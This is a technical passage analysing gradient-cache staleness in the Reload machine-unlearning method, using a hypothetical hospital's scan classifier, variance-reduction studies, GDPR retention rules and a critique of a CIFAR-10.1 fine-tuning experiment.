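If w is still close to w₀, the batch's sampling noise is nearly the same in the first two terms, so it mostly cancels. As w moves away from w₀, less of the noise cancels. The remaining noise therefore measures how stale the saved gradients are.

Defazio and Bottou (2018), in *On the Ineffectiveness of Variance Reduced Optimization for Deep Learning*, measured this noise as a *variance ratio*, the variance of the SVRG gradient divided by the variance of the ordinary batch gradient. A ratio below 1 means the saved gradient reduces the variance. A ratio of about 2 means the old and current batch gradients are uncorrelated, so subtracting one from the other adds their noise. SVRG needs a ratio below one third to justify its extra computation.

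They trained four image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with an initial step size of 0.1, which they divided by ten at epochs 150 and 220. To keep other factors from affecting the comparison, they used the same random crop of each image with both sets of weights and kept the old-weight calculations from changing the batch-normalisation averages.

| Network | Number of weights | Effect of the saved gradient before the first step-size cut |
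|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | About 62,000 | Variance two to four times lower |
| Small ResNet-18 | About 69,000 | Some reduction within epochs, early in training |
| DenseNet-40-36 | About 1.5 million | Variance higher for most of each epoch |
| ResNet-110 | 1.7 million | Variance higher for most of each epoch |

In the two larger networks, the saved gradient reduced the variance by only a factor of 2 after 2% of an epoch, which is 1,000 images, or about eight steps with batches of 128. By 11% of an epoch, or about 43 steps, the correction made the variance higher than with no correction at all. If the old and current batch gradients have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, the ratio of corrected to uncorrected variance is 2(1 − ρ). Under that assumption, the correlation had fallen to about 0.75 after eight steps and below 0.5 after 43.

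Saving gradients more often did not make the method work. Defazio and Bottou also tried a variant that computes the saved gradient on only 1,280 images and replaces it every ten steps. The variance was a tenth of its usual level at the first step but then rose quickly.

To find out why the larger networks did worse, the researchers compared LeNet with DenseNet at epoch 50. They measured how far the weights had moved since the last save, ‖Δ‖, and estimated the curvature, β, by dividing the change in the gradient by that distance. These are the two factors in the bound β‖Δ‖. The curvature was very similar in the two networks, but DenseNet's weights moved away much faster, so distance seems to explain most of the difference. Replacing the networks' activation function with a smoother one helped only slightly, and DenseNet still showed no significant reduction in variance.

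Staleness causes a different kind of error in SVRG than in Reload. SVRG computes both of its old terms at the same old weights, so they cancel on average however far the model has moved, and an aged gradient adds noise without pushing training in a consistent wrong direction. Reload subtracts a current gradient from an old one, so its error has a definite direction. The SVRG figures therefore show how fast gradients can age, but not how much a stale gradient would harm unlearning.

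### A repair that does not carry over to unlearning

In *A Coefficient Makes SVRG Effective*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2023) made SVRG useful in larger networks by multiplying its correction by a coefficient, α, that is usually below 1 and shrinks to zero over training. The best α at any moment equals the correlation between the old and current batch gradients times the ratio of their standard deviations. This value averaged close to 1 in a network with one layer, about 0.6 with two layers and about 0.4 with four. The ratio of standard deviations stayed near 1, so α fell mainly because the correlation weakened as training went on.

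On ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, standard SVRG raised the final training loss of ViT-B, a large image classifier, from 2.817 to 3.309, while SVRG with the coefficient gave a loss of 2.806. Accuracy on new images fell from 81.6% to 78.0% with standard SVRG and returned to 81.6% with the coefficient. For this network, the coefficient mainly kept the saved gradient from doing harm. The gains were clearer on some smaller datasets, such as one of pet photographs, where accuracy rose from 72.8% to 77.8%.

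The hospital can't fix Reload in the same way. In SVRG, α multiplies a difference that averages zero, so the average gradient stays correct for any α. In Reload, a coefficient on the cached gradient would shrink only one term of the subtraction. In the one-weight example, the cached gradient is 0, so multiplying it by any number leaves the estimate at +9.

### Slower ageing in gentle fine-tuning

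Defazio and Bottou's figures may overstate how fast a cached gradient goes stale in a deployed model. They come from training with large steps, and the saved gradient stopped increasing the variance once the researchers cut the step size. If gradients are of similar size, a smaller step size changes the model less at each step. Newatia and colleagues fine-tuned with a step size of 0.001, a hundredth of Defazio and Bottou's initial value. Developers often fine-tune language models with a step size of 0.00002, but usually with optimisers that rescale each step, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

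The total drift can still be large. Fine-tuning on 2,000 of the hospital's scans for 100 epochs in batches of 128 takes about 1,600 steps. Successive batches from the new machine also move the model in much the same direction, whereas much of the movement late in ordinary training is noise that partly cancels out.

According to *Model Merging* (2026), the drift after one epoch of plain gradient descent, in which the model takes a single step on the whole fine-tuning set, is exactly −η times the gradient on that set. After k such steps, the drift is approximately −kηG, where G is the fine-tuning gradient at the old weights, with an error that grows with η². The error in the hospital's subtraction is therefore about kηHG, which grows with the step size and the number of steps. It also tends to grow with the distribution shift, because a model that already performs well on the new scans has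 a small G and hardly moves.

*On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) measured the cosine similarity between gradients from different epochs of such fine-tuning. Cosine similarity is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The gradients from the first five epochs all had a similarity above 0.8 with the first epoch's gradient. The first epoch also contributed the largest share of the total gradient length. This suggests that much of the drift happens early, so stopping after one or two epochs may not keep the cached gradient usable.

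A similarity of 0.8 would be too low for the hospital, which needs to isolate the contribution of one scan in 500. Two gradients of equal length with that similarity differ by 63% of their length. The measurement also concerns the gradient on the fine-tuning data, while the cached gradient covers the original data.

*Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026) found much lower similarities in speech models fine-tuned on several dialects. In runs that converged, the similarity between one dialect's gradients at adjacent steps stayed near zero. A single step's gradient is usually computed on few examples, so noise may account for much of the difference from the epoch-level result. The paper also cautions that gradients with very many entries are often nearly perpendicular anyway, so a similarity near zero is weak evidence about the underlying loss.

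The most detailed recent measurements come from data selection, in which developers use gradients to pick the most useful training examples for a task. In *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026) saved a compressed gradient for each of 10,000 examples while fine-tuning two language models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-1B. They trained only a small set of added weights, with a step size of 0.00002. Later they scored each example by how well its saved gradient matched a fresh gradient for the target task, and compared the ranking with one from fully recomputed gradients.

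After 40 steps, the rank correlation between the two orderings was between 0.952 and 0.991, where 1 means identical. The gradients aged far more slowly than in the SVRG experiments, though the two measures are not equivalent. The top of the ranking was less stable, and the old gradients missed 10% to 22% of the examples that belonged in the top tenth. In one series of runs with Qwen3-4B, the share they identified correctly fell as they aged.

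| Steps since saving | Share of the top tenth identified |
|---|---|
| 40 | 86% |
| 80 | 74% |
| 160 | 70% |
| 240 | 69% |

Most of the loss came in the first 80 steps. Cached gradients also went stale faster near the start of fine-tuning. When Su and colleagues saved them at step 40 instead of step 80, the share after another 40 steps was only 63%, even though the rank correlation over all examples was 0.91. The overall correlation can therefore be high even when there are large errors among the few examples that matter.

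*ClusterUCB* (2025) also found that early gradients remain useful for choosing data. It grouped training examples by their gradients after 20 steps of fine-tuning Llama-2-7B, then used those groups in later epochs to decide which fifth of the gradients to recompute. The resulting models averaged 37.6 on four benchmarks, compared with 38.0 from recomputing every gradient and 36.6 from recomputing a random fifth.

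Both results are encouraging for data selection, but errors that don't affect ranking or grouping can still make subtraction inaccurate. If every example's score rises by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. In the hospital's subtraction, the same small change in each of 20,000 scans' gradients adds up to a large error. None of these studies measured how much fine-tuning on shifted data changes the gradient over the original training set, compared with the gradient of a small forget set.

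If the hospital still has the old model, it can make that measurement itself by computing the gradient over the 19,960 retained old scans at both the old and the new weights. The error is the old gradient minus the new one, apart from the small part due to the patient's forty scans. For comparison, the hospital can get the forget-set gradient at the old weights by subtracting the old retained-scan gradient from the cached gradient. If the error is comparable in length to the forget-set gradient, or longer, the hospital should not use the cached gradient with the current model. To have a usable cached gradient, it would have to recompute the gradient over all its training data after fine-tuning, while it still has the patient's scans.

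## Recomputing the gradient over all the data

Newatia and colleagues require this recomputation after every significant update to the model. The new sum has to cover the *cumulative dataset*, the original training data plus all the fine-tuning data. For the hospital, that means 20,000 old scans and 2,000 new ones.

They state the requirement in a few sentences and don't spell out a procedure. The hospital could follow these steps each time it finishes fine-tuning:

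1. Freeze the weights.
2. Compute the gradient on each of the 22,000 scans at those weights, and add the gradients up.
3. Save the sum with the model's version number and a list of the scans it covers.
4. Delete the old cached gradient, unless a pending request still depends on it.

The pass has to be separate from training because the weights change after every batch. Summing the gradients that the last epoch of fine-tuning already computes would save compute, but it would mix gradients from many slightly different models. The last epoch also covers only the new scans.

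The list matters because the subtraction assigns to the forget set everything that is in the cache but not in the retain set. If a technician deletes a corrupted file after the caching, its gradient ends up mixed with the gradient of the patient's forty scans. If someone adds a scan after the caching, the hospital makes the opposite error and subtracts a gradient that was never in the total. The hospital can catch both mistakes by checking its files against the list.

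The hospital should also save the sum at 32 bits per number. Newatia and colleagues lost nothing by using 16 bits, but they were removing a tenth of the data, whereas the hospital is removing forty scans out of 22,000, or 0.18%. Rounding to 16 bits can change a number by up to 0.05%, so for a weight on which all the scans have similar gradients, it could distort the forget-set gradient by about a quarter.

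The hospital can test the new cache on forty scans that it still has. It computes their gradient directly and compares the result with the cache minus the sum of the gradients for the other 21,960. The two should agree almost exactly. If they don't, the most likely causes are a mismatch in the data, random image cropping, or batch normalisation.

### What the pass costs

One pass takes about as long as one epoch of training on the same scans, or slightly less because it never updates the weights. Newatia and colleagues trained the classifiers in their main tests for 182 epochs, so a pass over the training data would add about 0.5% to the training time. In their CIFAR-10 test, unlearning took 26% as long as retraining, or about 47 epochs, so one extra pass would be short by comparison.

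The test of Reload on a fine-tuned model used 400 epochs of training, then 100 of fine-tuning. With those settings and the hospital's numbers of scans, the work would be as follows.

| Task | Scans | Passes | Gradient computations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 20,000 | 400 | 8,000,000 |
| Fine-tuning | 2,000 | 100 | 200,000 |
| Refreshing the cache | 22,000 | 1 | 22,000 |
| Computing the gradient on the patient's scans only | 40 | 1 | 40 |

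The refresh takes 0.3% as much computation as the two training stages together, and 11% as much as the fine-tuning alone. The second percentage rises when fine-tuning is shorter. If the hospital fine-tuned for only five epochs, the refresh would take more than twice as much computation as the fine-tuning.

The amount of computation also grows with the dataset. If the hospital fine-tuned every month on another 2,000 scans, the first refresh would cover 22,000 scans and the twelfth 44,000. The twelve refreshes would need 396,000 gradient computations in total, or about 5% of the original training.

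The comparison is much worse for large language models. Developers usually train them on most of their text only once or a few times, so a single pass over all of it could take nearly as much computation as the original training.

### Why the dataset has to be cumulative

The subtraction isolates the forty scans only if every other scan is in both sums and cancels. Let T be the 2,000 new scans. As before, D is the 20,000 old scans, F is the patient's forty and R is the other 19,960. After fine-tuning, the hospital's retain set consists of R and T together. If the hospital refreshes the cache on the old scans alone and then subtracts the gradient over its whole retain set, it gets

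∇L(D) − ∇L(R) − ∇L(T) = ∇L(F) − ∇L(T).

All these gradients are computed at the current weights, so none is stale. The extra term, −∇L(T), is a *coverage error*, caused by the two sums covering different data.

In the one-weight example, fine-tuning moved the weight from 0.1 to −0.1. Suppose the fine-tuning data were 20 points at −0.5. At the current weight, the gradients are:

- 90 × (−0.1 − 0) = −9 for the original points that stay
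- 10 × (−0.1 − 1) = −11 for the forget set
- 20 × (−0.1 + 0.5) = +8 for the fine-tuning points

The cumulative cache is their sum, −12, and the gradient over the cumulative retain set is −9 + 8 = −1. Subtracting gives −12 − (−1) = −11, the correct forget-set gradient. A cache refreshed on the original data alone would be −20, and subtracting −1 from that gives −19.

With the step size used earlier, the ascent step along −19 overshoots the reference weight of −0.167 and ends at −0.215. It overshoots because adding −∇L(T) to an ascent step has the same effect as an ordinary training step on the fine-tuning data, which moves the model further towards the new points.

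In a real model, thorough fine-tuning makes the gradient on the new scans small, which also shrinks the coverage error. But there are fifty times as many new scans as forget-set scans, so the error is as large as the forget-set gradient even when the average gradient over the new scans is 2% of the size of the average over the patient's forty scans.

The hospital can omit the new scans as long as it omits them from both sums. In the example, the sum at the current weight is −20 over the original data and −9 over the original retain set, so the difference is again −11. This shortcut is exact whenever the request concerns only original data. It saves the hospital little computation because the new scans are only a small part of the total, but it could save a lot for a developer whose fine-tuning data outnumber the original data.

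The shortcut can still change which weights Reload resets. Reload divides by the size of the cached gradient to compute the knowledge value, and that gradient is −20 for the original data but −12 for the cumulative data. Newatia and colleagues don't compare the two versions.

The shortcut also fails if the patient had a scan on the new machine. Suppose the request also covers 5 of the 20 points at −0.5. Their gradient is +2, so the correct total is −9. The cumulative cache gives −12 − (−3) = −9, while the shortcut still gives −11. To keep both options, the hospital could save one sum for the old scans and one for the new, both computed at the same weights. This doubles the storage, and a sum over fewer scans may reveal more about each scan.

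### Which orders of events work

A refreshed cache helps only if the hospital makes it while it still has the scans that it will later need to remove.

| Order of events | Does the subtraction work? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Train, cache, request, delete, unlearn | Yes | The weights haven't changed since the caching |
| Train, cache, fine-tune, request, delete, unlearn | No | The cache is stale |
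| Fine-tune, refresh, request, delete, unlearn | Yes | The cache covers the deleted scans at the current weights |
| Fine-tune, request, refresh, delete, unlearn | Yes, but wastefully | The gradient on the forty scans alone would be enough |
| Request, delete, fine-tune, unlearn | No | The old cache is stale, and a new one can't include the deleted scans |
| Request, delete, unlearn, fine-tune | Yes, if the cache was current | The unlearning is finished before the weights move |
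| Refresh, unlearn for one patient, second request, delete, unlearn | No | The first unlearning changed the weights |
| Refresh, unlearn for one patient, refresh, second request, delete, unlearn | Yes | The second cache matches the new weights |

Newatia and colleagues tested Reload with a refreshed cache after fine-tuning, and the next section covers their results.

If the hospital deletes the forty scans, fine-tunes and only then tries to unlearn, a new pass can cover only the retained scans. Subtracting the retain-set gradient from the new gradient sum then gives zero for every weight. In the one-weight example, the new cache and the retain-set gradient would both be −1. The old cache is no better, since it gives +9 instead of −11.

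The software might not report an error. With a forget-set gradient of zero, the ascent step does nothing, and every knowledge value becomes ε divided by the size of the cached gradient plus ε. Reload would then reset the weights with the largest gradients on the retained scans, whether or not they were connected to the patient. The final fine-tuning could restore normal accuracy, so the hospital might believe the removal had worked.

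Unlearning itself makes the cache out of date because it changes the weights. In a ResNet-18, Reload's reset alone replaces about 1.1 million weights.

In the one-weight example, the weight is −0.167 after the first removal. Suppose the developer then receives a second request, to remove 10 of the 90 points at 0. Those 10 points have a gradient of −1.67 at that weight. The remaining 80 points at 0 and the 20 at −0.5 have a gradient of −6.67. Subtracting this from the old cache of −12 gives −5.33, more than three times the correct value. If the first forget set's −11 is also subtracted from the old cache, the estimate becomes +5.67, which has the wrong sign. A cache made after the first removal would be −8.33, and subtracting −6.67 from it gives the correct −1.67.

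The hospital can avoid the extra pass by handling several requests together. As long as the weights don't change, it can use one cache to recover the combined gradient of any number of deleted scans. If a second request arrives during the first unlearning run, the hospital can go back to the model that run started from and remove both patients' scans at once. The first patient then waits longer, and their scans continue to influence the deployed model in the meantime.

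### Ways around the failing order

When a request arrives shortly before planned fine-tuning, the hospital can *unlearn first*. The existing cache still matches the model, and the hospital can delete the scans immediately. But fine-tuning has to wait until unlearning is finished, and meanwhile the classifier keeps making mistakes on images from the new machine. Fine-tuning could also bring back some of what the hospital removed.

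Keeping the forty scans until the unlearning is finished requires no extra computation and lets the hospital choose a method that uses the forget set directly. However, it prolongs the dataset risk that Reload is meant to end.

Alternatively, the hospital can use less compute by computing the forget-set gradient before it deletes the scans. This takes forty gradient computations, which would probably finish in seconds. Newatia and colleagues acknowledge that Reload needs no cache when the forget set is available, because it can compute the gradient directly. The hospital can then add the retain-set gradient, computed at the same weights, to get the full gradient needed for the knowledge values.

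Refreshing a cache over 22,000 scans is useful only if scans may disappear before anyone can compute their gradient, for example because another department's system deletes them automatically when a patient asks. Otherwise, the hospital can run one short computation before each deletion and doesn't need the cache.

The saved gradient is valid only at the weights where the hospital computed it, so it also goes stale if the hospital fine-tunes the model before unlearning. In the one-weight example, it would be −9 instead of −11. It is also more sensitive than the cumulative sum, because an attacker wouldn't have to subtract anything to isolate the patient's contribution. The hospital should delete it as soon as the unlearning finishes.

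*Retraining* works in every order and needs no record of the deleted scans. The hospital would have to repeat about eight million gradient computations and then the fine-tuning. Retraining may be the only option if the scans are gone, the model has changed and the hospital has kept nothing else.

If the hospital still has the model from before fine-tuning and its cache, it can return to that model, unlearn there and repeat the fine-tuning on the new scans. This adds 200,000 gradient computations to unlearning, far fewer than retraining requires. The hospital should therefore keep an old cache while a request from before the fine-tuning is pending. Once that request is complete, it should delete both the old model and its cache.

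### How much fine-tuning calls for a refresh

Newatia and colleagues ask for a new cache after "significant" updates but don't define the word. The studies of ageing gradients in the previous section don't provide a tested threshold for unlearning either, so any cut-off the hospital chooses is a working rule that it would have to test on its own model.

The hospital can gather the evidence during each refresh. Before deleting the old cache, it adds up the new gradients separately for the scans that the old cache covered. Subtracting that sum from the old cache gives the exact error that a stale subtraction would have made, which is the same for every patient. The hospital can then compute the gradients of, say, twenty individual patients and divide the length of the error by the length of each gradient.

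If that ratio, r, is below 1, the stale estimate still points broadly in the right direction, with a cosine similarity to the true gradient of at least √(1 − r²). For r = 0.5, the similarity is at least 0.87. In the one-weight example, r is 20/11, or about 1.8, and the estimate has the wrong sign.

A low ratio doesn't guarantee that Reload resets the right weights. The hospital should also compare the tenth of the weights it would reset using the old cache with the tenth it would reset using the new one. Two random selections of that size would share about 10% of their weights, so an overlap near 10% means the old cache has become useless for choosing which weights to reset.

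After several updates, the hospital may learn that some kinds of fine-tuning leave the old cache usable. To validate a threshold, it would still have to run trial removals with caches of different ages and compare the results with a retrained reference model, because neither r nor the overlap measures how much error remains after Reload's final stage.

This check saves no computation the first time, because it requires almost the same pass as the refresh. Comparing the gradients of only 1,000 random old scans at the old and new weights would take 2,000 gradient computations instead of 22,000. This sample can reveal severe drift, but it can rarely rule out harmful drift. If the changes in individual scans' gradients vary by about 10% of the length of a typical forget-set gradient, their average over 1,000 scans is uncertain by about 0.3%. That is more than the 0.2% change at which the error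 is as large as the signal from the patient's forty scans. A hospital that removes single patients should therefore refresh after every fine-tuning. Sampling makes more sense where forget sets are large or a full pass takes a lot of computation.

### Keeping data in order to delete it

Refreshing the cache requires the hospital to keep all its training scans for as long as it updates the model. Newatia and colleagues argue that this fits normal industry practice, because organisations usually keep full datasets for versioning, debugging and compliance until someone asks for deletion. This claim is plausible, but they offer no evidence for it, and it doesn't settle whether such storage is lawful or desirable.

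The requirement is compatible with the method's main aim, since the hospital can still delete a patient's scans on the day of the request. But patients who never ask for deletion remain exposed to dataset risk for as long as the model is in use. Refreshing is only part of the cause, because Reload needs the whole retain set for each removal even if the hospital never fine-tunes.

Article 5 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) limits personal data to what an organisation needs for its stated purposes. It also forbids keeping the data in identifiable form for longer than those purposes require, with exceptions for scientific research and public archives. The organisation must be able to show that it complies. Debugging or compliance might justify keeping the scans, but the hospital would have to show why it needs all of them and for how long, and could not simply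 cite common practice. Keeping everyone's scans so that the hospital can later unlearn a few people's would be especially hard to justify under the article.

Suppose the hospital therefore sets a time limit, and 5,000 of the old scans reach it. If it deletes them and keeps the existing cache, the next subtraction will give the gradient of those 5,000 scans together with the next patient's forty. Recomputing the cached gradient over the remaining 17,000 scans fixes this for later requests. But the hospital can then no longer use subtraction to remove the influence of the expired scans, which is still in the model.

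When a patient asks a hospital to erase their data, Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires the hospital to do so "without undue delay" if one of several grounds applies, such as the patient having withdrawn consent when the hospital has no other legal basis for using the data. Exceptions include legal obligations, public health and research that erasure would seriously impair. A hospital may therefore have to keep a scan in the patient's medical record, but that doesn't automatically justify keeping a second copy for training.

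Article 12 gives the hospital one month to tell the patient what it has done, and allows two more months if the requests are complex or numerous. This deadline applies only to the reply, so it doesn't allow the hospital to keep the scans for three months.

Neither article mentions unlearning or trained models, so any permission to keep data temporarily for unlearning would have to depend on which delays count as "undue". A delay of a few minutes to compute a gradient on forty scans seems easy to defend. Keeping the scans for months to process them with other requests seems much harder, especially when the hospital could save the gradient and delete the scans.

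A refresh can also conflict with Article 18, which lets patients restrict the use of their data in some circumstances, such as while the hospital considers an objection. The hospital may store restricted data, but it generally needs the patient's consent for any other processing, which would presumably include computing a gradient. A refresh during that period might therefore have to leave out the patient's scans. If the hospital later upheld the objection and deleted the scans, it could not use the new cache to unlearn them.

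Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reports that EU governments agreed on a negotiating position in October 2026 that would explicitly let developers train AI on personal data without consent, on the basis of a legitimate interest. If a hospital used a patient's data on that basis, the patient would have no consent to withdraw and would need another ground for erasure, such as an objection. The proposal is not yet law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

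## The experiment on a classifier fine-tuned with shifted images

Newatia and colleagues ran one experiment in which they fine-tuned a model before unlearning. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs, until it labelled 99.76% of its training images correctly. Then they fine-tuned it for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10.1, a small set of new images in the same ten classes, which raised its accuracy on those images from 30.8% to 99.2%. They recomputed the cached gradient over both datasets and used Reload to remove a random 10% of the images, with ten random seeds. They ran separate tests for removing images from CIFAR-10, from CIFAR-10.1, and from both.

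### The shift between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built CIFAR-10.1, a new test set, in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*. Researchers had used the original test set to choose between models for years, and the team wanted to know whether high scores would hold up on images nobody had used that way. They picked unused pictures with the same keywords from Tiny Images, the collection of 80 million web pictures that CIFAR-10 came from. One researcher selected candidates and another checked them. The team removed near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 images and ran no classifiers until the set was complete.

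The set is much smaller than CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists one version with 2,021 images and another with 2,000. Newatia and colleagues don't say which version they used.

Recht and colleagues describe the difference from CIFAR-10 as "only a minute distributional shift", yet every classifier they tested did worse on the new images. Typical ResNets fell from about 93% accuracy to 85%. The best model fell from 97.1% to 93.0%, and a simple model built on random image features fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. A follow-up, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), found accuracy drops of 3% to 15% across a broad range of models.

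An ordinary ResNet should therefore score about 85% on CIFAR-10.1 before any fine-tuning. The ResNet in the unlearning experiment scored 30.8%, far too low for the shift alone to explain.

### A network that memorised its images

In a separate test without fine-tuning, Newatia and colleagues trained a reference model, apparently by the same recipe, on CIFAR-10 with a random tenth of the images left out. It classified only 36.2% of the omitted images correctly. Those images come from the same distribution as the training set, so this is roughly the accuracy such a network would have on any new CIFAR-10 images. About 64 points of the 69-point difference between 99.76% and 30.8% would therefore have appeared on ordinary unseen CIFAR-10 images, and the shift accounts for the other five or so.

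Published results can't be used to check whether five points is a normal drop for such a weak network. Recht and colleagues found that accuracy on the new set is about 1.62 times accuracy on the old one, minus 65.5 points. They fitted this formula to models that scored roughly 80% to 97%, so for a network at 36.2% it gives an impossible −7%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) reports two weaker classifiers that reached 44% and 55% on CIFAR-10.1, better than the formula predicts.

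An accuracy of 36% on new images is low, given that the same architecture reached 94.4% in the main tests of Reload. Those tests used a step size of 0.1, while this experiment used 0.001. The usual recipe, as in *unlearning CIFAR10.ipynb*, a notebook for the 2023 unlearning competition, combines the larger step size with random crops, mirror images and a penalty on large weights. Newatia and colleagues don't mention the last three for this experiment. The small step size and a lack of varied images are plausible causes of the memorisation, but the team didn't investigate it.

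The network seems to have memorised the fine-tuning images as well. Its 99.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 was measured on images it had just trained on. When the team removed a tenth of CIFAR-10.1, the reference model labelled 32.4% of the removed images correctly, compared with 30.8% for the original model before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have barely improved accuracy on new images of the same kind.

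### Results of the three removals

The table compares the three tests with the earlier one in which the team removed CIFAR-10 images without fine-tuning. Each gap is the average absolute difference between Reload and the reference.

| Measure | No fine-tuning | CIFAR-10 images removed | CIFAR-10.1 images removed | Images from both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference's forget accuracy | 36.2% | 34.6% | 32.4% | 35.8% |
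| Gap in forget accuracy (points) | 0.46 | 0.57 | 2.85 | 3.88 |
| Gap in average loss on the forget set | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Attack success on the reference | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Gap in attack success | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| KL divergence on the forget set | 4.04 | 3.45 | 3.95 | 3.97 |
| KL divergence on the retain set | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 1.04 |
| Reference's retain accuracy | 99.5% | 92.3% | 99.7% | 89.4% |
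| Reload's retain accuracy | 99.99% | 98.2% | 98.9% | 99.7% |

With a refreshed cache, Reload removed CIFAR-10 images about as well after fine-tuning as without it. The gaps of 0.57 and 0.46 points differ by much less than their standard deviations of about half a point. Another test without fine-tuning, on a similar model, had a gap of 1.62 points.

The 2.85-point gap for CIFAR-10.1 images may be mostly due to chance. A tenth of that dataset is only 200 images, so the gap amounts to about six images. Random variation in which images are chosen for such a small set can easily shift accuracy by three points.

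The 3.88-point gap in the last test is harder to explain. CIFAR-10 is at least 25 times the size of CIFAR-10.1, so its images should make up about 96% of a random tenth of the combined data. The gap should therefore be close to the 0.57 points for CIFAR-10 alone, but it is almost seven times as large. Newatia and colleagues don't comment on this. The reference's retain accuracy also varied most in that test, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points, so unstable training may be part of the reason.

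The network generalises poorly, labelling about 99% of memorised images correctly but only about 35% of unseen ones. The gap was only about five points in the main CIFAR-10 tests, so the loss of memorised labels is easier to see here. An unlearned model that scores within four points of 35% on the forget set has lost nearly all the labels it had memorised there.

However, Reload may not account for the whole result, because fine-tuning on CIFAR-10.1 could already have erased some of the memorised CIFAR-10 labels. The team doesn't report forget accuracy after fine-tuning but before unlearning.

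The membership inference results agree with the accuracy results. Before fine-tuning, an attacker who guessed "member" whenever the model's label was correct would have been right about 82% of the time on equal numbers of training and unseen images. After unlearning, the team's attack did about as well as on the reference, where it was close to chance.

The KL divergences are much less favourable. If one model gives an image a 90% chance of being a cat and 10% of being a dog, and another gives the reverse, the divergences in both directions add up to 3.5, which is about the average in these tests. The unlearned model and the reference can both label 35% of the forget set correctly but get different images right.

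The divergence was already 4.04 without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning did not cause this disagreement. In the main CIFAR-10 test, where the network generalised well, the divergence was 0.53. The references in the three tests had an average loss of 2.33 to 2.70 on the forget set, worse than the 2.30 they would have got by giving every class a 10% chance. They were often confidently wrong, and two networks trained separately may well be confidently wrong in different ways. The team doesn't report the divergence between two retrained references, so readers can't tell how much of the 3.5 to 4 divergence comes from imperfect unlearning.

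### An unexplained reference

Reload's model had higher retain accuracy than the reference in two of the three tests, by 5.8 and 10.3 points. A ten-point difference on the retain set makes a model a worse match to the reference, even if the model is more useful. Newatia and colleagues, however, present their results as stronger performance than the retrained baseline.

They don't say how they trained the reference. They generally define it as a model trained from scratch on the retain set, which would mean mixing the old and new images in a single stage. Single-stage training doesn't fit the results well. On CIFAR-10 alone, the reference reached 99.5% on its retain set, and adding about 2,000 images should hardly have changed that figure.

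Two-stage training would explain the lower figures better. If the team trained the reference on the remaining CIFAR-10 images and then fine-tuned it only on CIFAR-10.1, it would have started to misclassify some of the CIFAR-10 images during fine-tuning. Its 99.7% in the test on CIFAR-10.1 images also makes sense if the retain set in that test was just the other 1,800 CIFAR-10.1 images, which the reference had trained on last. This explanation fails if that retain set also included CIFAR-10 images.

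Reload's last stage would then explain why its model scored higher. That stage trains on the whole retain set, so the model learns the old images again, while a two-stage reference finishes training on only the new ones. The KL divergence on the retain set also fits this explanation. It was about twice as high as without fine-tuning in the two tests where retain accuracy differed most, but only slightly higher in the third.

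In the test on CIFAR-10 images, the standard deviation of the reference's accuracy is 0.00 on the forget set but 0.6 on the retain set. Ten independently trained references are very unlikely to have exactly the same accuracy on thousands of unseen images. The team may have reused one reference for the forget-set measures, or the figure may be an error. Either way, the 0.57-point gap is less certain than you would expect from ten seeds.

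### No test of the stale cache

Newatia and colleagues conclude that recomputing the gradient after fine-tuning makes Reload effective on shifted data, and they call recomputation an inherent requirement. The experiment supports only the first claim, and only partly, because every run used a refreshed cache. The argument that recomputation is required relies on the algebra of stale gradients, which shows that the subtraction is incorrect but not how much worse a stale gradient would make the final model.

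The experiment shows that Reload can work on a fine-tuned model when it has the right forget-set gradient. Adding runs with the old cache would have taken little effort. In the main CIFAR-10 test, Reload took 26% as long as retraining, so at that rate ten more runs would have taken less time than three retrainings.

It is hard to guess how those runs would have turned out. Fine-tuning took only about 800 steps, if the team used batches of 256 as in its main tests, compared with about 78,000 for the original training. The team was also removing a tenth of the images, and a stale gradient does far less harm in a removal that large than in removing one patient's scans. But if the reference lost seven points on old images during fine-tuning, the gradient over those images had probably changed a great deal. The team doesn't report how far the weights moved or how much the gradient changed.

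They ran no other unlearning method on the fine-tuned model either. The most useful comparison would have been plain fine-tuning on the retain set, which came slightly closer to the reference than Reload in the main CIFAR-10 test. Without that comparison, we don't know how much the ascent step and the reset contributed.

### Designing the missing test

A better test would start with a network that generalises. The recipe in *unlearning CIFAR10.ipynb* is suitable if the tester switches off random crops and fixes the batch-normalisation averages when computing gradients. After fine-tuning, the tester would unlearn the same forget set from the same model in six ways.

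| Version | What it uses | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Stale cache | Gradient saved before fine-tuning, minus the current gradient on the retained original images | Harm from staleness |
| Cache refreshed on original data | Current gradient on all original images, minus the current gradient on the whole retain set | Harm from leaving out the fine-tuning data |
| Cache refreshed on cumulative data | Current gradient on all the data, minus the current gradient on the whole retain set | The procedure that Newatia and colleagues recommend |
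| Direct forget gradient | Current gradient on the forget set itself | Whether the cumulative subtraction is correct |
| Random reset | No forget-set gradient; resets a random tenth of the weights, then fine-tunes on the retain set | Whether it matters which weights Reload resets |
| Plain fine-tuning | The retain set only | What the last stage achieves alone |

It is worth doing one extra run with the cache refreshed on original data, subtracting only the retained original images. If a request concerns only original images, this removes the coverage error and leaves only the changed denominator in the knowledge values.

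The experiment needs several levels of drift, so the tester could unlearn from copies of the model saved after 0, 1, 5, 20 and 100 epochs of fine-tuning. At zero epochs the cached gradient is still current, so it should give the same result as the direct gradient. At each later point, the tester would record how far the weights had moved and the size of the stale gradient's error relative to the forget-set gradient.

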